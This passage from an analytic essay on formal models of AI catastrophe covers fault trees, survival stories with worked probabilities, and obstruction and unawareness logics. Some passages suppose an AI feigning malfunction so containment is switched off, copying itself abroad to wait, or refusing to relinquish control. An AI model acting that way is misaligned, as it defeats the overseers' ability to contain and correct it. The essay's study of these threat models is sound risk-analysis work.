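The rule concerns the protecting group's moves, not human moves in general. If one developer wants to prevent a catastrophe and its rival discovers a faster way to extend AI authority, the discovery counts as a move for the others. New technology may also give both sides moves. For example, engineers might build the override as a remote command that shuts down AI systems everywhere. If someone could steal the command and disable the systems that guard against an attack, the override could make the safe region larger or smaller, and the rule does not determine which.

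People can also find moves they have overlooked more easily for themselves than for an AI. For example, they can hold an exercise to learn whether a hospital could run without its AI systems. To learn what a very capable AI could do, they have to imagine its moves or provoke it into showing them, and provoking it may be dangerous.

### What is lost when states are merged

A model can also leave out possibilities, or seem to contain extra ones, because its states are too coarse. When states are merged into groups, the coarse model usually allows a move from one group to another if the detailed model allows a move from some state in the first to some state in the second. Every path in the detailed model then has a counterpart in the coarse one, but the coarse model may also contain paths that the detailed model doesn't allow.

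The earlier coarse model merges DEPENDENT and ENTRENCHED into a single state, here called AUTHORITY. It correctly shows that every path from SUPERVISED to CATASTROPHE passes through AUTHORITY. In general, anything that holds on all paths in the coarse model also holds on all paths in the detailed one, if it concerns only features that the merged states share. But the coarse model has a two-step path from SUPERVISED to CATASTROPHE, whereas the detailed model requires at least three steps.

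Such false paths can hide lock-in. If the AI cannot give up control, the world cannot return to SUPERVISED from ENTRENCHED. The coarse model still includes a path from AUTHORITY to SUPERVISED, because the world can return from DEPENDENT. An analyst who used only the coarse model would conclude that society could always recover from AI authority, although one step from DEPENDENT to ENTRENCHED would make recovery impossible.

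A modeller who merges states must also decide what humanity can do in the merged state. The cautious choice is to give humanity only the moves it has in all of the original states, and to let the AI pick the worst result that any of them allows. Every guarantee in the coarse model then holds in the detailed one, but some guarantees in the detailed model are lost. In the version with the override, for example, DEPENDENT would no longer count as safe, because ENTRENCHED has no override. Giving humanity the override throughout AUTHORITY would be worse, because ENTRENCHED would then count as safe.

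Merging states loses nothing that CTL can express if the merged states have the same relevant features and can move in one step to the same groups. The 97 states of ruins from the earlier example meet this condition, so merging them back into CATASTROPHE does not change the answer to any question about whether humanity survives.

### A fault tree from 2016

Published models of AI catastrophe also have to decide what to list and what to merge. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers draw to show which combinations of failures could cause an accident, for instance at a nuclear power plant. Their model is now mainly of historical interest. It covers an AI that repeatedly improves itself, a process they call takeoff, until it is far more intelligent than people and able to dominate the world.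 In the model, catastrophe requires six conditions:

- Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
- People create an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Further layers break some of these conditions into causes. For example, an attempt to give the AI safe goals may fail because of a mistake in theory, a coding error or interference by an adversary. Many layers also have a branch labelled "other", so that the tree covers causes nobody has identified.

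Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. They are also uncertain about the structure of the tree. In one part, developers may build four kinds of safety measure into the AI before takeoff and may take further measures during it. Nobody knew whether any one of the four built-in measures would be enough or all four were necessary, or whether developers had to succeed at both stages or only one. The diagram marks both places with "AND/OR?".

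The answer could matter more than the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four built-in measures fails with probability 0.5, as do the measures during takeoff, and that the failures are independent.

| Built-in measures needed | Stages that must succeed | Chance that the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| any one | either | 3% |
| all four | either | 47% |
| any one | both | 53% |
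| all four | both | 97% |

All four rows use the same chance of failure for every measure. An analyst who estimated those chances perfectly but misjudged how the measures combine could still be wrong by a factor of 30.

The model's five possible interventions, which include boards to review risky research and restrictions built into the AI, are decisions, while everything the AI does is a random event. The distinction matters when an AI could respond to a safeguard. In one escape mentioned in the paper, the AI pretends to malfunction so that people switch off its containment. A modeller could give this event a different probability for each safeguard, but would first have to work out how the AI would respond, which is what a two-player model is meant to do.

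A fault tree also cannot locate a point of no return. It shows which conditions are jointly enough for catastrophe, but it gives their order only where a label mentions it. One part of the model assumes that no human attempt to make the AI's goals safe could succeed after takeoff, because a superintelligence would presumably be impervious to intervention. This assumption removes human actions from the set of choices, so any conclusion that people are helpless after takeoff depends on the assumption being correct.

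### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin instead with the ways humanity might survive. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
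- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Here "destroyed" means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or domination so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. AI systems that held political control but left people free in their personal lives would not count, so whether ENTRENCHED counts depends on what private life is like under it. Barrett and Baum, by contrast, assume in their model that losing control of humanity's destiny is not in itself a catastrophe.

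Let s₁ be the probability that a technical plateau occurs, s₂ the probability of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, s₃ the probability that alignment succeeds if both plateaus fail, and s₄ the probability that oversight succeeds if everything else has failed. Then

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people.

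| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. For example, somebody who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75 per cent, given that both plateaus fail, to keep the risk below 5 per cent. The evidence for the conclusion has to come from their arguments that each story faces serious obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting every country to accept a ban, and not from the multiplication itself.

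Two of their figures need correcting. For someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance, they calculate a risk of 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be about 32, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. They also write that the strong optimist gives survival a chance 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between the two estimates of the chance of destruction. The two estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99 and 34 per cent, differ by a factor of about three.

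### Whether the stories cover everything

The formula is exact only if the four stories include every way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues consider some odd cases, such as aliens who intervene to save us and AI systems that fail at every attempt to destroy us. They also consider a world in which several hostile AI systems keep fighting one another, and treat it as an extreme form of oversight.

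In the commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung objects to this treatment of conflict between AI systems. Nobody oversees such systems in the ordinary sense, so some of the arguments against oversight do not apply to them. If there are enough of them and they coordinate poorly, perhaps none can destroy humanity on its own, just as no single human can. Cappelen and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate, and that over thousands of years one bad period would be enough. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI systems would coordinate better than people do. Copies of one system that respond identically to the same situation would provide little protection against one another.

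Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would make the list complete, but Dung argues that this does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of a category without some idea of what it contains. This objection also applies to the "other" branches in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, which make the tree logically complete but do not show how likely they are.

Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because analysts may overlook ways to survive. Arguments from particular routes to disaster give a lower bound, because analysts may overlook other routes. He recommends using both. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

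These are bounds only if the estimates for the listed stories are right. Suppose the moderate optimist has overlooked a fifth story that would succeed half the time if the other four failed. The true risk is then about 3 per cent instead of 6.25. But if the optimist has also overestimated the original four, and each has only a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, the true risk is about 6.5 per cent even with the fifth story included, which is above the supposed upper bound.

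### Independence and choice

Cappelen and colleagues' formula does not require the stories to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. But people may find such probabilities hard to judge and use unconditional ones instead. Suppose there is an even chance that powerful AI systems will be easy to understand. If they are, alignment and oversight each have a 90 per cent chance of success; if not, 10 per cent. Each story then has a 50 per cent chance overall. The chance that both fail is 41 per cent, but somebody who assumed independence would put it at 25 per cent. If alignment has failed, the systems are probably hard to understand, so the chance that oversight will succeed falls to 18 per cent.

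The stories also mix facts with choices. A technical plateau depends on what science allows, but people can decide whether to impose a ban. A government that gives a ban a 20 per cent chance may be forecasting its own choice, as in the earlier example of extending AI authority.

A choice that makes one story more likely may make another less likely. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no city is lost, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system destroys humanity. Suppose preventing accidents raises the chance of successful oversight from 50 to 60 per cent but lowers the chance of a ban from 30 to 10 per cent. If we ignore the other two stories, the chance of destruction rises from 35 to 36 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen,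 because one accident may barely affect the chance of a ban and preventing it avoids the direct harm. They recommend more work on ensuring that any accidents or near misses lead to restrictions.

A survival story is also only a kind of path. Even if four such paths exist and are likely, perhaps no group can ensure the world takes one of them.

### Logics in which agents change the model

In some logics, agents can change which choices are available. One line of work began with Johan van Benthem's *sabotage game*, in which a traveller tries to reach a goal on a network while a demon deletes connections. *Obstruction logic* describes strategies for a similar game. Each connection has a weight, and before every step the demon can block connections whose total weight is within a fixed limit. The blocked connections reopen after the traveller moves. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024)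 adds chance to the game, and *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) adds clocks.

Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026) make the changes permanent in *On Angels and Demons*. In one of their logics a demon removes connections, in another an angel adds them, and in a third both act at the same time and may cooperate or compete. The names imply no moral judgement, since a demon might remove a connection that leads to disaster.

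Their running example is a computer system. A user who enters the wrong password gets stuck in an error state, and one who logs in successfully may go on to a module reserved for administrators. A security engineer with a budget of 2 can permanently remove the connections that lead to this module. With a budget of 1, an angel can add a connection from the error state back to the login page. The user can then always leave the error state, but may choose not to. Similarly, adding a path from ENTRENCHED to SUPERVISED would not help humanity if only the AI could take it.

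The four-state model can show why it matters whether a change is permanent. Let a regulator be the demon and everyone else, including the AI, the traveller. Suppose that ENTRENCHED has connections to two catastrophes, a war and a plague, and that the regulator can block only one connection per step and cannot block the one from DEPENDENT to ENTRENCHED. If every blocked connection reopens after a step, the regulator cannot guarantee safety when the world starts in DEPENDENT, because in ENTRENCHED it cannot block the connections to war and plague at the same time. If removals are permanent, it can remove the connection to war while the world is still in DEPENDENT and the connection to plague if the world reaches ENTRENCHED, after which it never has to act again. In Kittel and colleagues' terms, permanent removal can turn a region that needs management for ever into a shelter.

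These logics still fix in advance the states, their features and the weight of every connection between two states, including connections that do not exist yet. A model whose connections change is therefore equivalent to a larger model that never changes, in which each state specifies both the world's position and the connections that currently exist. Four states have 16 possible connections, counting those from a state to itself. If every state must keep at least one way out, there are 50,625 possible networks and 202,500 states in the larger model. The rule on extra moves also applies to the larger model, which still leaves out any move that nobody has given a weight. The growth in size also makes the logics hard to use. Catta and colleagues prove that checking whether a formula is true is PSPACE-complete for both the demon's logic and the angel's, so no fast general method is known.

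Other logics allow changes in who controls what. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) criticises an earlier logic in which each agent controls a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, and extends it so that one agent can give control of a fact to another. This fits the first step of the four-state model well, because humanity can hand over authority by itself, but only the AI can then give it back. Dynamic coalition logic, which *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) cites, grants or revokes "dictatorial powers", meaning one agent's power to determine the next state alone. The first logic still assumes a fixed list of agents and facts, and the second a fixed list of agents and states.

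### Moves that nobody has thought of

In all of these logics, the agents know what changes are possible. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo's *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2006) drops that assumption. It describes the true game together with the game as each player understands it, including what each player thinks the others are aware of. In the version of the four-state model that includes seizure, humanity might know only the original model. It would then conclude that it was safe in SUPERVISED, which follows from the original model but is false in the true game.

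Players may also suspect that they have overlooked something. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a *virtual move*, a placeholder for a move that a player cannot describe but believes another player may have. The player has to estimate how good or bad the results of that move might be. In this theory, the modeller still has to list every move in the true game in advance. Somebody studying a past negotiation may have such a list, but nobody has one for the future of AI.

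Adding virtual moves too freely also makes strict guarantees useless. If the AI might have an unknown move in every state, and that move could lead anywhere, the safe region is empty whatever the facts are. A modeller who suspects unknown moves therefore has to judge how likely they are and what they could do.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) proposes a rule for how probabilities should change when somebody discovers a new possibility. The rule keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio to each other. Suppose people give the AI a 70 per cent chance of yielding in DEPENDENT and a 30 per cent chance of resisting, and then discover that it might instead copy itself to another country and wait. If they give this a probability of 10 per cent, the others become 63 and 27 per cent, still in the ratio of seven to three.

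The rule does not determine the 10 per cent. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the discovery provides no evidence about the old possibilities. If people learn of the new option by catching an AI preparing to use it, they should probably also raise their estimate of the chance that the AI would resist. In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø extended the theory to people who expect to discover results they cannot yet describe. Such people can give "something else" a probability and a value, but the theory still treats their present actions as known and cannot describe the undiscovered results.

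### Public conflict and reversals

The choices that modellers overlook are often political. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios in which humanity gradually loses influence to AI, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, leave out organised opposition and major social conflict, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process. The many feedback loops in these scenarios all make the danger worse. The paper uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval caused by people expecting radically advanced AI, and argues that it could come before the technology does.

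The paper argues, in part, that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Beliefs about AI could likewise create coalitions and political demands before most of the expected effects have occurred. The paper also uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door. Inventors open it, but people still decide whether to go through.

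The earlier example of delegation can illustrate what difference opposition could make. There, the share of important decisions delegated to AI, x, grew by 20 per cent a year if people did nothing. Suppose that opposition increases as AI makes more decisions, and takes back 0.4x² a year:

dx/dt = 0.2x − 0.4x²

If the share starts above 0 and below 0.5, it now rises towards 0.5 and never reaches the limit of 0.9. With opposition half as strong, it would eventually pass the limit. A scenario that includes only the first term on the right would predict the same early growth in both cases, so it would be hard to tell from early data whether the share would pass the limit.

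Opposition helps only while people still have effective moves. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs workers, but not on one whose AI systems do all the work. The process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could weaken this kind of leverage before most people feel a need to use it. Conflict can also create dangerous moves. In the paper's own history of weapons, governments and scientists respond to one another by building ever more destructive arms. Opposition therefore refutes the claim that disempowerment happens on every path, but whether it makes disempowerment less likely depends on who organises, when, and what their opponents do.

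### Claims that AI is inevitable

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the history of a more general claim, that AI will transform society whatever happens. "Strong transformationalists" consider this inevitable, which in the terms used here is an AF claim, meaning that every path leads to the transformation. "Weak" ones consider it only likely, which is a claim about probability.

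The computer scientist Vernor Vinge made the strong claim in print in 1983. He was more confident that the transformation would come than about how, and wrote that the process was "not important". Ten years later he proposed three mechanisms: accelerating technological progress, machines that design better machines, and people's desire to outdo competitors. Ray Kurzweil added a supposed law of history. He accepted that each technology eventually stops improving, but argued that a new one always takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

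Such extrapolations predate computers. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal production to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Even a regular past trend is evidence from a single path, though Adams's failure does not show that current forecasts are wrong. Nick Bostrom, whom Fisher and Severini classify as a weak transformationalist, made the claim conditional on the trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible.

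Vinge's third mechanism has a different weakness, which is that it assumes superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. This predicts what people will choose but leaves open whether they could choose otherwise. In the four-state model, even if someone is certain that humanity will extend AI authority, the table still includes the path on which humanity keeps supervision. To show that the transformation is inevitable in the strict sense, one would have to show that people don't have that alternative.

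Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to be first. The earlier example of a company with an equally safe rival shows how. If r is the chance that the rival would deploy at once, waiting was worth 8(1 − r) to the company and deploying was worth 4, so it would wait only if r was below one half. If two companies are in this position, both deploy when each thinks the other has a 60 per cent chance of deploying, and both wait when each thinks the chance is 30 per cent. Either belief leads the companies to act in a way that seems to confirm it, although their options are the same in both cases.
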